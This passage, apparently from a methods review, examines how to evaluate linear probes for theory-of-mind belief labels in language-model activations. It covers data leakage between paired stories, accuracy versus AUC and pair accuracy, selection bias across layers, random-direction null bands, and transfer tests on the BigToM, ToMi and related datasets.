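These tests matter for the below-chance early-layer scores that Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The scores came from probes for the protagonist label and appeared in all 12 of their models. The researchers suspect spurious features, which may arise because early layers mix the representations of individual tokens. They report the same problem in their reproduction of the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, whose code replaces every accuracy below chance with 50%.

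Bortoletto and colleagues left their own below-chance scores unclipped, which was the better choice. Raising such scores to chance makes an attention head whose probe was right 35% of the time look the same as one that carries no information, and it hides the most visible sign of pair leakage.

Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, since a probe has to memorise stories before it can copy labels between them. Scores rose to chance when training stopped within 10 iterations. This fits both overfitting alone and copying between siblings with opposite labels, because a probe that hasn't yet memorised anything has nothing to copy. The permuted-label control separates the two accounts better. Probes trained on permuted labels can overfit as badly as any others, so overfitting alone should have pushed their scores below chance too. They scored at chance, which fits the sibling account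 because permuting the labels should remove that effect. This is an inference from the published results that Bortoletto and colleagues do not draw.

The four rows of each BigToM story have the right structure for such an effect. Take any row of Noor's story and compare its labels with those of its three siblings:

| Sibling | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|
| Same statement, other version | Same | Opposite |
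| Other statement, same version | Opposite | Opposite |
| Other statement, other version | Opposite | Same |

Both studies read the activation at the last token, just after the statement. In early layers this activation probably depends mostly on nearby words, so the closest sibling should be the one with the same statement. That sibling has the same oracle label and the opposite protagonist label. If, under an 80/20 row-level split, the probe predicts this sibling's label whenever the sibling is in the training set and guesses otherwise, the calculation for paired rows in the previous section applies. Its accuracy approaches 10% for the protagonist label and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% for the oracle label.

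There is a second way to reach this result for the protagonist label, which doesn't depend on which sibling is closest. Let $f(s,a)$ be the probe's score for one story, where $s$ is 1 if Noor sees the swap and $a$ is 1 if the statement names almond milk. Assume that an early layer has not yet combined the two facts, so the activation is the sum of a part for the story, a part for $s$ and a part for $a$. Any linear probe then satisfies

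$$f(0,1) = f(1,1) + f(0,0) - f(1,0)$$

The protagonist label is "true" for (1,1) and (0,0) and "false" for (1,0) and (0,1). Suppose (0,1) is held out and the probe classifies the other three rows correctly in training. Then $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,0)$ are positive and $f(1,0)$ is negative. Since $f(0,1) = f(1,1) + f(0,0) - f(1,0)$, $f(0,1)$ must be positive, and the probe gets the held-out row wrong. The same happens whichever of the four rows is held out. Under a random 80/20 split, a test row has the other three rows in its group in the training set about 51% of the time.

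The published scores go in the predicted directions. In the experiments by Bortoletto and colleagues, oracle accuracy was high from the first layers and reached 95% even in Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters. Protagonist accuracy was below chance in early layers. But the oracle result is weak evidence of leakage, because the milk named last could also reveal the oracle label.

Zhu and colleagues found many attention heads that were informative about the oracle label, but not in the initial layers. This is harder to explain by leakage, because copying siblings should have raised oracle accuracy in those layers too. Their probes read only 128 numbers per head, which leaves less room to memorise individual stories. That might explain the difference, but the same limit should also have weakened the effect on the protagonist label.

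Zhu and colleagues trained and evaluated their probes on stories that were not in the benchmark's test set. This protects their later experiments on the model's answers from leakage, but the four rows of a probe story could still have been divided between the probe's training and evaluation sets. The official code page of Bortoletto and colleagues, last updated in August 2025, doesn't show how they split their data, because it contains only a README file marked "Under construction". The below-chance scores are consistent with a row-level split, but they do not establish that either group used one.

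The Zhu group's data-splitting code would show whether they kept all rows from each story together. A rerun with whole stories held out would test whether splitting stories between training and test sets caused the below-chance accuracy. If it did, early-layer accuracy for the protagonist label should rise to about 50%. If accuracy stayed below chance, split stories could not be the cause, and the next check would be whether the folds broke some other balance in the data. The middle-layer scores need the same rerun, because leakage could have raised or lowered them.

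## Reading accuracy and AUC across layers

Fitting one probe per layer on the running dataset gives 32 test scores, which form a layer profile when plotted against layer number. Researchers usually look at how high the profile gets, where it peaks and where it starts to rise. The choice of metric can change all three, and the peak also depends partly on chance.

### Accuracy, AUC and pair accuracy

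Accuracy is the share of test rows that fall on the correct side of the probe's threshold.

AUC, the probability that a random positive row outscores a random negative one, does not use the threshold. With a tie counting as half, it is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,+}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,-}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of row $i$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative rows. A test fold of 20 stimuli has 100 rows under each label, so there are 10,000 comparisons. Only 20 × 25 = 500 of these are between two versions of the same stimulus. The other 95% are between different stimuli, such as a false-belief version of Ines's story and a true-belief story about other people and another object.

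Pair accuracy keeps only the comparisons within a stimulus. The experimenter averages the scores of the five paraphrases of each version, and pair accuracy is the share of stimuli whose false-belief average is the higher of the two. Three invented stimuli, with a threshold of zero, are enough to make the metrics differ:

| Stimulus | False-belief score | True-belief score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
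| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The probe classifies four of the six versions correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. The false-belief score is higher in six of the nine comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.67. Pair accuracy is 100% because the false-belief version of every stimulus scores higher than its true-belief version.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose the names, objects and places in each stimulus add the same offset to the probe scores of both its versions, and these offsets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. If the two versions of every stimulus differ by exactly 1, pair accuracy is still 100%. For two rows from different stimuli, the difference between the offsets has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt2$, so the AUC is $\Phi(1/(3\sqrt2))$, or about 0.59, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each version lies half a point from the middle of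 its stimulus, so accuracy is $\Phi(0.5/3)$, or about 57%. Gandhi and colleagues credited a language model only when it got both versions right, and by that standard this probe would succeed on 13% of the stimuli.

Accuracy can also fall to chance while AUC and pair accuracy stay perfect. Suppose a probe scores every false-belief story 1 and every true-belief story −1, with a threshold of 0. If the test stories are longer than the training stories and the extra length adds 5 to every score, the scores become 6 and 4. AUC is still 1.0 and pair accuracy 100%, because the probe's direction still separates the two classes. But both scores are above the threshold, so the probe labels every story as false belief and is right half the time.

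When each version of a stimulus has one row, high accuracy guarantees high pair accuracy. If 90% of rows are correct, at least 80% of stimuli have both versions correct, and those pairs must be in the right order. Perfect pair accuracy, however, guarantees only 50% accuracy.

Accuracy is the right measure for detecting false-belief stories one at a time, because a single story comes without its partner. Pair accuracy is better for testing whether a model's activation changes consistently when only the character's belief changes. It is also more generous, because the scoring assumes that exactly one of the two versions is a false-belief story and counts a tiny difference as much as a large one. Experimenters should therefore report all three measures. They should also check how their code handles ties. A bag-of-words classifier gives both versions of a key story the same score, so its pair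 accuracy should be 50%, but code that counts ties as successes would report 100%.

### Scores from different folds

Five-fold cross-validation produces five probes at each layer, each with its own weights and threshold, so their raw scores have no common scale. Suppose the first probe scores false-belief rows 1 and true-belief rows −1, with a threshold of 0, while the second scores them 5 and 3, with a threshold of 4. Each probe is perfect on its own fold. If the experimenter pools the scores from both folds, every true-belief row from the second fold outranks every false-belief row from the first, and the AUC drops to 0.75. With five perfect probes whose scores are spaced far apart, a fifth of the comparisons fall within a fold and are all correct. The rest are correct half the time, so the pooled AUC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

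Subtracting each probe's threshold fixes this example, but it leaves differences in scale when the inner loop selects a different penalty or layer for each fold. It is safer to compute the AUC inside each fold and average the five values. Accuracy doesn't have this problem because each probe has already turned its scores into decisions. Pair accuracy doesn't either, because the same probe scores both versions of a stimulus.

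Fold size affects what the averaged AUC measures. If each fold holds one stimulus, all 25 comparisons in it are between two versions of the same story, and the average is close to pair accuracy. In the example with offsets, this average would be 1.0, compared with an AUC of about 0.59 across stimuli. Two studies that both report "cross-validated AUC" may therefore report different quantities.

### Counting stimuli instead of rows

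The standard error of a score depends on how the errors fall within a stimulus. For the running dataset at an accuracy of 50%, four simple patterns give very different values:

| Pattern within a stimulus | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|
| All ten rows are right or wrong independently | 1.6 points |
| The paraphrases of a version agree, but the two versions are independent | 3.5 points |
| All ten rows are right, or all ten are wrong | 5 points |
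| The probe gives all ten rows the same label | 0 |

The last pattern has no error because five of the ten rows are always right. A real probe mixes these patterns in unknown proportions, so a formula based on a count of 1,000 rows will usually be wrong.

Treating the stimulus as the unit of analysis works in every case. For accuracy, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 stimuli's shares of correct rows, divided by $\sqrt{100}=10$. For AUC, the experimenter can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Within each fold, she draws 20 stimuli with replacement, keeps all ten rows of each, and recomputes the AUC. She then averages the AUCs over the folds. She repeats the whole procedure 2,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95% interval.

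Yen used a bootstrap of this kind, with the person in each biography as the unit. The choice of unit made little difference there. On one contrast, the interval was 0.866 to 0.939 when resampling people and 0.863 to 0.940 when resampling single claims. The two were close because the 67 positive claims came from 63 different people. With ten rows per stimulus, the widths of the two intervals could differ by a factor of three.

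The same approach applies to differences between layers, which can be reliable even when the layers' intervals overlap. Suppose accuracy is 72% at layer 16 and 68% at layer 12, each with a standard error of 4 points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 5.7 points. But both scores come from the same stories, and if the per-stimulus differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is only 2 points.

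An interval over random splits measures how precisely researchers know a probe's average accuracy on the stories they used, and gives little indication of how the probe would do on a fresh set. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on 100 random splits of the data and reported each attention head's average accuracy with a 95% interval. The best head on the protagonist label averaged 78.3%, with an interval of 77.4% to 79.2%. If this is the usual interval for a mean, accuracy on single splits had a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Ten thousand splits would narrow the interval to about a tenth of a point either side of the average without adding any new stories.

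### The best of many layers

Papers often report only the best layer's score. Even if none of the 32 layers carries any information about belief, the highest score will tend to be above 50%.

The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 5 points, the best of 32 uninformative layers would therefore average about 60% accuracy, and the best of 1,024 uninformative attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) would average 66%. With the naive standard error of 1.6 points, the best layer would average only 53%, so an experimenter who calculates the standard error from the number of rows will also underestimate this bias.

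Neighbouring layers are not independent, because they share a residual stream. If the chance errors of any two layers have a correlation of $r$, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$:

| Correlation between layers | Average score of the best of 32 uninformative layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 1 | 50% |

In real models, nearby layers correlate more than distant ones, so a score that is high by chance at one layer tends to be high at neighbouring layers too. This produces a smooth hill in the profile, which looks more convincing than a single spike, but its smoothness is not evidence of a real effect.

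Selection may explain a small discrepancy in the results of Zhu and colleagues. In their main text, they report that a group of heads exceeds 80% on the protagonist label, but the best average over 100 splits is 78.3%. When single splits vary by 4.6 points, the highest of many similar heads in any one split will easily pass 80%. This is an inference, as they do not comment on the difference. They corrected for multiple tests when they showed that their ten best heads exceeded 75%, but they had picked those ten from 1,024.

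The simplest way to deal with the bias is to choose one layer before looking at any test scores, such as the layer that did best on another dataset. However, the information may be in a different layer. Nested cross-validation instead chooses the layer using only the training stimuli, then evaluates it on the test stimuli.

The third is a maximum-statistic permutation test, which lets the experimenter look at every layer and still get a valid answer:

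1. Compute the score at all 32 layers and keep the highest.
2. For each stimulus, toss a coin and on tails swap the labels of its two versions.
3. Refit the probes at all 32 layers with these labels and again keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 such maxima.
5. Count the maxima that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000.

If 12 of the 999 maxima equal or exceed the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000 = 0.013. The test compares a best layer with other best layers, so both sides have the same selection bias. It also accounts for the correlation between layers without estimating it. The test requires 32 × 5 × 999, or about 160,000, probe fits, and more if the inner loop chooses settings each time. A significant result shows that at least one layer carries information about the label, but not which one, or whether the best layer is really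 better than the second best.

### Yen's transferred probe and the null band

Permuting labels is a weak test for a probe trained on one task and applied to another, because randomly chosen directions may pass it too. A more direct test is to compare the probe's score with a null band, the range of scores that uninformative probes or directions get on the same rows.

In the experiment with altered biographies, Yen measured how wide this range can be. In the most controlled contrast, all the claims came from the same altered texts under the same instruction, and the model had restored the true year in 108 of them and copied the altered year in 62. The probe, trained on 852 activations from the question-and-passage data, reached an AUC of 0.98 on these claims at the last layer.

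Yen scored the same claims along 1,000 random directions. At the last layer, the middle 95% of AUCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91, and this range was at least 0.6 wide at every layer. An AUC of 0.84 at layer 25 falls inside the range for random directions, so it is less impressive than it looks on its own.

A random direction can do this well when a few dimensions contain most of the variation. Suppose one dimension varies far more than all the others together, and the two groups differ along it by two standard deviations. Nearly any weighted sum of the activation then follows that dimension, with an AUC near 0.92 if the sign is positive or near 0.08 if it is negative. Yen considers this kind of explanation plausible but did not test it.

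The permutation test could not reveal the problem. It took the maximum over layers 8 to 28 and gave a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 permutations. But with 108 and 62 independent claims, any AUC above about 0.59 differs from chance at the 5% level, and a large share of random directions would exceed 0.59.

Yen therefore tested each layer against 2,000 new random directions and applied the Holm correction for testing 21 layers, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. Yen drew the directions in three ways and ran the test on two contrasts. The first compared claims that drew on the model's own knowledge and contradicted the biography with claims faithful to the biography. The second compared restored years with copied years.

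| How Yen drew the random directions | Corrected p at the last layer, contradicting vs faithful claims | Corrected p at the last layer, restored vs copied years |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Following the variation in the training activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Following the variation in the claims' activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The probe beat the null at the last layer under two of the three methods, and at no other layer under any method. (Yen reports one of two methods in the abstract but two of three in the body and conclusion.) The result at the last layer is suggestive at best, because the method under which it failed is the most demanding: its directions are weighted towards the dimensions in which these particular claims differ most. Before running the comparison, Yen had decided that the probe would have to beat the null at half the layers or more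 to support a transferable signal at most layers, and it fell far short of that.

A fourth null used 100 probes trained on shuffled labels, which were too few for any result to reach significance. The smallest p-value that 100 draws allow is 1/101, and multiplying it by 21 to correct for multiple comparisons gives 0.21. With the same correction for 32 layers, an experimenter needs at least 639 draws before any single layer can reach 0.05.

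Yen also trained probes directly on the claims. Their AUC was at least 0.98 at every layer for restored versus copied years, and 1.00 for telling which variant of the biography a claim came from. Linear probes could thus reach a high AUC on almost any distinction in this dataset. At the last layer, the transferred probe also separated the two variants with an AUC of 0.76, which may explain part of its success.

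For a probe trained and tested on the key stories, the permuted labels already provide a fair comparison. A band of random directions still takes little compute and shows how easy the two conditions are to separate. If many random directions score above 0.9 or below 0.1, the conditions differ along the dimensions where activations vary most, and a surface cue is a likely reason. The band is essential when the probe is tested on stories of another kind.

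### Published layer profiles

Three studies report probe performance across layers for the labels used in this field. All of them used models from 2023 or earlier, so the performance levels they report are weak evidence about current systems.

| Study | Model | What the probe read | Label | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | One attention head | Oracle | 97.8% |
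| Zhu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | One attention head | Protagonist | 78.3% |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Residual stream | Oracle | 95% |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | Residual stream | Protagonist | About 80% |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Pythia-12B | Residual stream | Protagonist | About 60% |

On Mistral-7B, the ten best heads for the oracle label lie in layers 13 to 15, each with an average accuracy above 97%. The ten best for the protagonist label all lie in layer 10, with average accuracies between 76.5% and 78.3%. Zhu and colleagues also split each head's accuracy by condition. One head in layer 10 was right on 82.9% of true-belief rows but only 70.5% of false-belief rows, while the best head was more even, at 80.7% and 76.2%. The four-way probe, which predicts both labels at once, reached 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

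Bortoletto and colleagues found a similar pattern of accuracy across layers in all 12 models. Oracle accuracy approaches 100%, sooner in larger models, while protagonist accuracy starts low and rises only in the middle layers. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions or chat made a large difference at small sizes, adding up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but almost none for Llama-2-70B.

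Bortoletto and colleagues report that accuracy at each model's best layer rises with the logarithm of model size in the base Llama-2 models ($R^2 = 0.98$) and linearly with size in the chat versions. Each curve has two free parameters and is fitted to three models, so a close fit was likely whatever the true relationship. Using the best layer also somewhat favours bigger models, which have more layers to choose from. Pythia-70m has 6 layers and Llama-2-70B has 80. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.3 for the largest of 6.

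Pythia-12B's 60% accuracy is especially doubtful because it is the highest among 36 layers. In the running dataset, the highest accuracy among uninformative layers could be that high. How likely this is for BigToM depends on the number of test stories and the correlation between layers. Bortoletto and colleagues also say that the Pythia models' accuracy is too low to distinguish clearly from their control with permuted labels.

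Probe accuracy for the condition label, true or false belief, can also be plotted across layers. In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) adapted a task from an earlier study of single neurons in people's brains, in which 49 of 212 neurons fired differently in true-belief and false-belief trials. The language-model version had 76 trials, written in pairs. In one false-belief trial, Ned photographs an apple on a tree and leaves, unaware that the wind then blows the apple to the ground. A question about his belief follows, worded identically in both trials of the pair.

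Jamali and colleagues read activations only at the tokens of the question. Those tokens are the same in both conditions, so any difference in the activations must have come from the story. They trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty at each layer and tested it on trials outside the training set. Falcon-40b had the highest accuracy, 81% at layer 25. Models with at least 12 billion parameters averaged 75%, and those with 7 billion or fewer averaged 67%.

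A separate test checked each number in the activation for a difference between the true-belief and false-belief conditions. In Falcon-40b, the share of numbers with a significant difference was zero from the input up to layer 8 and peaked at 6.3% in layer 25. Some numbers pass a significance test by chance, so the comparison with scrambled stories is more informative than the percentage itself. Scrambling the words lowered the share significantly in large models but not in small ones.

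*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) calls the result potentially suggestive evidence that such representations emerge in language models. This caution is justified because 76 trials make only 38 pairs, and even if all 76 were independent, an accuracy of 81% would have a standard error of 4.5 points. Holding out trials also leaves pair leakage possible, whereas holding out pairs would have ruled it out.

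Scrambling the words of the stories lowered the probes' average accuracy to 55%. A word such as "unaware" survives scrambling, so if the probes had relied on such words alone, their accuracy might have stayed higher. But the control can't rule out that the model processes scrambled text so differently that it doesn't carry information about these words forward to the question. Training a separate classifier on word counts from the original stories would have tested more directly whether such words could explain the probes' accuracy.

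The models did much worse at answering than the probes did at telling the conditions apart. On false-belief trials, the models chose the right word 52% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. The activations therefore differed between conditions even in models that mostly failed to identify what Ned believed. Either the activations contained information about his belief that the models didn't use in their answers, or the probes found a difference between the stories that has little to do with belief.

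### What a rise at a middle layer means

When a probe fails at layer 5 and succeeds at layer 15, this shows that a weighted sum of the layer 15 activation at that token predicts the label. It does not show that the model works out the character's belief between those layers, because at least three other things can produce the same improvement.

The model may have worked out whether the belief was true or false at an earlier token. In the key stories, the sentence "Ines sees Tomas but not Lea" comes before the closing remark about the time. At the last word of that sentence, the model could combine it with the order of the moves in an early layer, and an attention step could carry the result to the final full stop several layers later. A probe at the full stop would show only when the result arrived there. The profile from Jamali and colleagues has the same limit, since they read activations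 only from the question, and the relevant information had to reach those tokens from the story.

The information may also have been present in a form that a linear probe can't use. For example, an activation might contain who saw the swap and which milk the statement names, but not whether the two match. A small neural network could compute the match from that activation. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy rose overall when they replaced their linear probes with networks that had one hidden layer of 256 units. A linear probe may therefore score low at an early layer even if the activations there already contain the information needed to compute the match.

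Finally, a rise can come from a drop in everything else. Return to the probe whose scores differ by 1 between the two versions of each stimulus, and let the offsets between stimuli shrink from one layer to the next:

| Standard deviation of the offsets | Accuracy | AUC | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 0.59 | 100% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.92 | 100% |

The effect of belief is the same size in every row, but accuracy rises by 27 points because names and objects interfere less. An experimenter who plotted only accuracy would think a belief signal was emerging. Plotting pair accuracy as well is an easy way to catch this mistake, because its flat line shows that the signal was present throughout.

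A peak marks only the layer where a particular kind of probe works best, so the order of the peaks may not be the order in which a model computes the labels. On Mistral-7B, the best heads for the protagonist label are in layer 10, and the best heads for the oracle label are in layers 13 to 15. This doesn't establish that the model computes what Noor believes before it computes what is in the pitcher. Bortoletto and colleagues could read the oracle label from the residual stream in the first layers of other models, long before the protagonist label. The two studies used different models and probed different parts of the network.

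A fall in accuracy or AUC in the late layers is just as ambiguous. The model may have stopped representing the belief, or it may have added so much information about the next word that the belief is harder for the probe to detect.

Measuring probe accuracy across layers at several tokens helps explain why it rises at a particular layer. Suppose a probe can read the condition label from layer 9 onward at the end of the sentence about what Ines saw, but only from layer 14 onward at the final full stop. The later rise then probably reflects information moving between tokens, so the earlier token is the better place to start looking for the computation. Settling this requires changing the activations at the earlier token and checking whether those at the full stop change too.

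## Testing the probe on new wording, stories and tasks

In the running dataset, every false belief arises because someone moves an object without the character seeing it. A probe that does well on held-out stimuli may therefore have learned a direction for false belief or only for unseen moves. To find out which, the experimenter has to test it on stories that differ from the training set in more than names and objects.

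### From new stimuli to new datasets

The easiest test for a probe uses new stimuli in a familiar template. Success shows that the probe works for new people, objects and places. If it fits its training stories perfectly but fails this test, it has probably memorised those stories.

A new template is a harder test. The experimenter could, for example, rewrite the key story as a letter in which Lea describes moving the key. A good score shows that the probe doesn't depend on one sentence structure. A poor score could mean that the probe learned a phrase the letter lacks, or that the letter's style raises all the probe's outputs, so the old threshold no longer separates the two classes.

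A harder test changes how the false belief comes about:

| Cause of the false belief | Story | False-belief ending | True-belief ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed move | Tomas puts the key in the blue tin. Later Lea moves it to the red tin. | Ines sees Tomas but not Lea. | Ines sees Lea but not Tomas. |
| Lie | The fuse is in the drawer. Omar lies to Petra that it is in the cupboard, and Ruth tells her it is in the drawer. | Petra trusts Omar but not Ruth. | Petra trusts Ruth but not Omar. |
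| Wrong label | A sealed jar holds salt. The label on its lid says "sugar" and the one on its side says "salt". | Jonas reads the lid but not the side. | Jonas reads the side but not the lid. |

A probe that detects only unseen moves would have nothing to detect in the story about the jar, so success on all three kinds of story would be much better evidence of a direction for false belief. Failure could also mean that the model represents missing an event, believing a lie and reading a wrong label separately, with no shared representation of false belief.

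In these examples, the character with the false belief always relies on the source named first. Half the stimuli need to reverse this order, because otherwise a probe that detects only the order could pass every test.

Testing a probe on another dataset changes the wording, the length and often the question at once. Success is impressive if the score lies outside the null band, which was very wide when Yen moved a probe from question-and-passage data to biographies. Failure could come from any of these differences, so it makes sense to run the narrower tests first.

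### Frozen and retrained probes

An experimenter can test a probe on altered texts in two ways. Training a new probe on activations from the altered texts tests whether a linear probe can still recover the information. Applying the old probe unchanged tests whether the information still lies along the same direction. Papers often describe both as tests of "robustness" or "generalisation", although they can give opposite results.

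If a change of wording adds the same vector to every activation, the frozen probe's accuracy can fall to 50% while its AUC stays the same, as in the earlier example of longer test stories. A retrained probe loses no accuracy because it learns a new threshold. If the change instead makes false beliefs move the activation at right angles to the old direction, the frozen probe's AUC falls to 0.5, while the retrained probe again loses no accuracy. Both probes fail if the model no longer carries information about whether the belief is true or false to the token where the experimenter records activations.

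If the frozen probe does better than the retrained one, the retrained probe probably had too little data.

Freezing a probe means keeping its weights, its threshold and the means and standard deviations used for scaling unchanged. If the code recalculates the means on the new texts, it silently corrects a shifted threshold. The training and test stimuli also have to stay separate. Training a probe on the original wording of Ines's story and testing it on an altered version would bring back paraphrase leakage.

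### A worked transfer table

Suppose the experimenter adds 100 stimuli about lies and 100 about wrong labels to the 100 about missed moves. She trains a probe on each kind of story and tests it on all three. When she trains and tests on the same kind, she uses stimulus-level folds. Every probe trains on 80 stimuli, so training set size doesn't affect the comparison.

A simple invented model makes the results easy to calculate. Each activation has two numbers, and each number varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.

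- In all three kinds of story, a false belief raises the first number by 1 and a true belief lowers it by 1.
- In stories about lies, the first number is also 3 higher in every row, perhaps because these stories contain more reported speech.
- In stories about labels, the writer has left in a surface cue, which raises the second number by 3 in false-belief rows and lowers it by 3 in true-belief rows.

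With plenty of data, the probes would get these accuracies and AUCs:

| Trained on | Tested on missed moves | Tested on lies | Tested on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed moves | 84%, 0.92 | 51%, 0.92 | 84%, 0.92 |
| Lies | 51%, 0.92 | 84%, 0.92 | 51%, 0.92 |
| Labels | 62%, 0.67 | 58%, 0.67 | Nearly 100%, 1.00 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the scores of probes tested on the kind of story they were trained on. The highest of these three scores is for false beliefs caused by a label, and it comes mostly from the surface cue. An experimenter who trained a new probe for each kind of story, and never tested it on the other kinds, would see only the diagonal. She would probably take the high score to mean that the model represents false beliefs best when a label causes them.

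The missed-move probe does as well on label stories as on its own, so its direction and threshold both carry over. On stories about lies, it still ranks the stories well (AUC 0.92), but its accuracy is only 51% because every score is 3 too high and it calls nearly all of them false beliefs. The lie probe's threshold is too high for the other two kinds of story, so it calls nearly all of them true beliefs. In all three of these cells, the experimenter can restore accuracy to 84% by moving the threshold to the average score of the new stories. She needs to know that half of them are false-belief stories, but not which ones.

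A new threshold barely helps the label probe. It raises accuracy on lies from 58% to 62% and leaves accuracy on missed moves at 62%. This probe weights the second number in its input three times as heavily as the first, and that second number is only noise outside the label stories. The missed-move probe works on label stories, so they do contain the shared direction, but the second number was an easier way to separate them in training.

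If there were no shared representation, and false beliefs in label stories changed only the second number, all four cells that pair label stories with another kind would have an AUC of 0.5. A probe fitted to its template can also fail a single transfer, so the experimenter needs to test in both directions to tell the two cases apart.

Training on several kinds of story reduces the problem. If she trains on both missed moves and labels, then tests on lies, linear discriminant analysis reaches an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.67 after training on labels alone. The surface cue works in only half of the training stories, so it gets less weight. The plain difference of means reaches only 0.78.

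### Four changes to the BigToM prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues tested how four changes to the prompt affect probes for the protagonist and oracle labels. They expected two of the changes to lower accuracy and two to raise it.

| Change | In Noor's story | Expected effect | Protagonist accuracy | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Ten random tokens come before the statement | Lower | Generally lower | Stays high |
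| Misleading statement | "The water valve is closed" follows the statement | Lower | Lower in all models | About 95% |
| Time specification | The statement begins with "In the end" | Higher | Generally lower | Stays high |
| Initial belief | The story says early on that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Higher | Higher | Stays high |

Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent the omniscient view robustly, while their representations of other people's beliefs are "brittle". How well the results support this depends on whether they froze or retrained their probes, which the paper does not state. They probably retrained them. They read activations at the last token, and in their example of the misleading prompt, the sentence about the water valve comes last. A frozen oracle probe would have to recover the truth of the previous statement from an activation at the end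 of a different statement, and 95% accuracy seems very unlikely in that case. A retrained probe could learn to read that information wherever the model stores it.

If they did retrain, the results show that the protagonist label became harder to read at the last token, but not whether its direction changed.

The misleading statement about the water valve can't have damaged the model's representation of Noor's belief at the last token of the relevant statement. The text up to there is the same in both prompts, and later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so a probe reading that token would give the same score in both. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects how much information about Noor the model carried past the irrelevant sentence, where that information may have been of little use.

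The effect of the random tokens is harder to interpret. If the tokens differed from row to row, they added variation unrelated to the label. That variation could lower a retrained probe's accuracy even if the model followed the story just as well. Using the same ten tokens in every row would rule out this explanation.

The gain from stating the initial belief is more informative, because simple copying can't produce it. A statement that the pitcher contains oat milk repeats Noor's initial belief in both versions, but the protagonist label is "true" only in the false-belief version, so the probe still needs information about whether she saw the swap. The added sentence may help the model track what she believed before the swap.

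Bortoletto and colleagues describe their baseline prompt as the one Zhu and colleagues used, but their printed examples end with "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", where Zhu and colleagues used only "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". If Bortoletto and colleagues ran the prompts as printed, their statements already specified whose view to take, so the two studies' protagonist scores are not directly comparable.

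### BigToM and ToMi

Zhu and colleagues used ToMi, a benchmark whose stories are lists of short, numbered sentences, to compare probes across datasets. In one story, Evelyn and Owen are in a cellar, where there is a belt in a bathtub. Evelyn leaves, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope. The text for the probe ends with an action, "Look for the belt in the bathtub", instead of a statement about the belt.

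Zhu and colleagues trained separate four-way probes on BigToM and ToMi. Across the attention heads of Mistral-7B, the accuracies on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.86, averaged over 100 random seeds, so heads that were informative about one dataset tended to be informative about the other. The directions that the probes learned for statements true to the protagonist and false to the oracle were only moderately similar between the datasets.

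Information about the oracle label could account for much of the correlation, which makes it weaker evidence about false belief. A four-way probe scores about 25% on a head with no relevant information and about 50% on a head that carries only the oracle label, because it gets that label right and guesses the other. Many heads carry the oracle label, but few carry the protagonist label. Comparing the heads' accuracies on the protagonist label alone would be a better test.

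Zhu and colleagues compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a head with 128 dimensions, random directions would typically have a similarity within about 0.09 of zero, so even a fairly low value can exceed chance. A frozen probe would still lose a lot of accuracy at such a value. If a probe trained on ToMi scores 80% on ToMi, and the activations vary equally in all directions, a BigToM direction with a similarity of 0.5 to that probe would score about 66% on ToMi, even with the best threshold. One with a similarity of 0.2 would score 57%. Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so measuring similarity can't replace testing the frozen probe on the other dataset.

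Zhu and colleagues found more similar directions when they compared three tasks within BigToM: inferring a character's belief from what the character saw, predicting the character's action, and inferring the belief from the action. But these tasks use the same story outlines, so the same people, objects and events recur in all three, which may partly explain the closer match.

Zhu and colleagues reused the BigToM directions on ToMi to change the model's answers, not to classify its activations. Adding the directions to Mistral-7B's activations while it answered raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, compared with 63.3% for random directions. This suggests that the directions have some relevance to ToMi, but it doesn't show how well a frozen BigToM probe would classify ToMi's rows.

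### Videos with restricted views

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* extended probing to models that process video as well as text. It introduced GridToM, a dataset of short animations in which two coloured triangles move between three rooms. In one, the yellow triangle sees the white triangle enter the red room, and yellow then goes into the green room. White later moves to the purple room. Yellow sees this move if it left its door open, but if it shut the door, it still believes white is in the red room.

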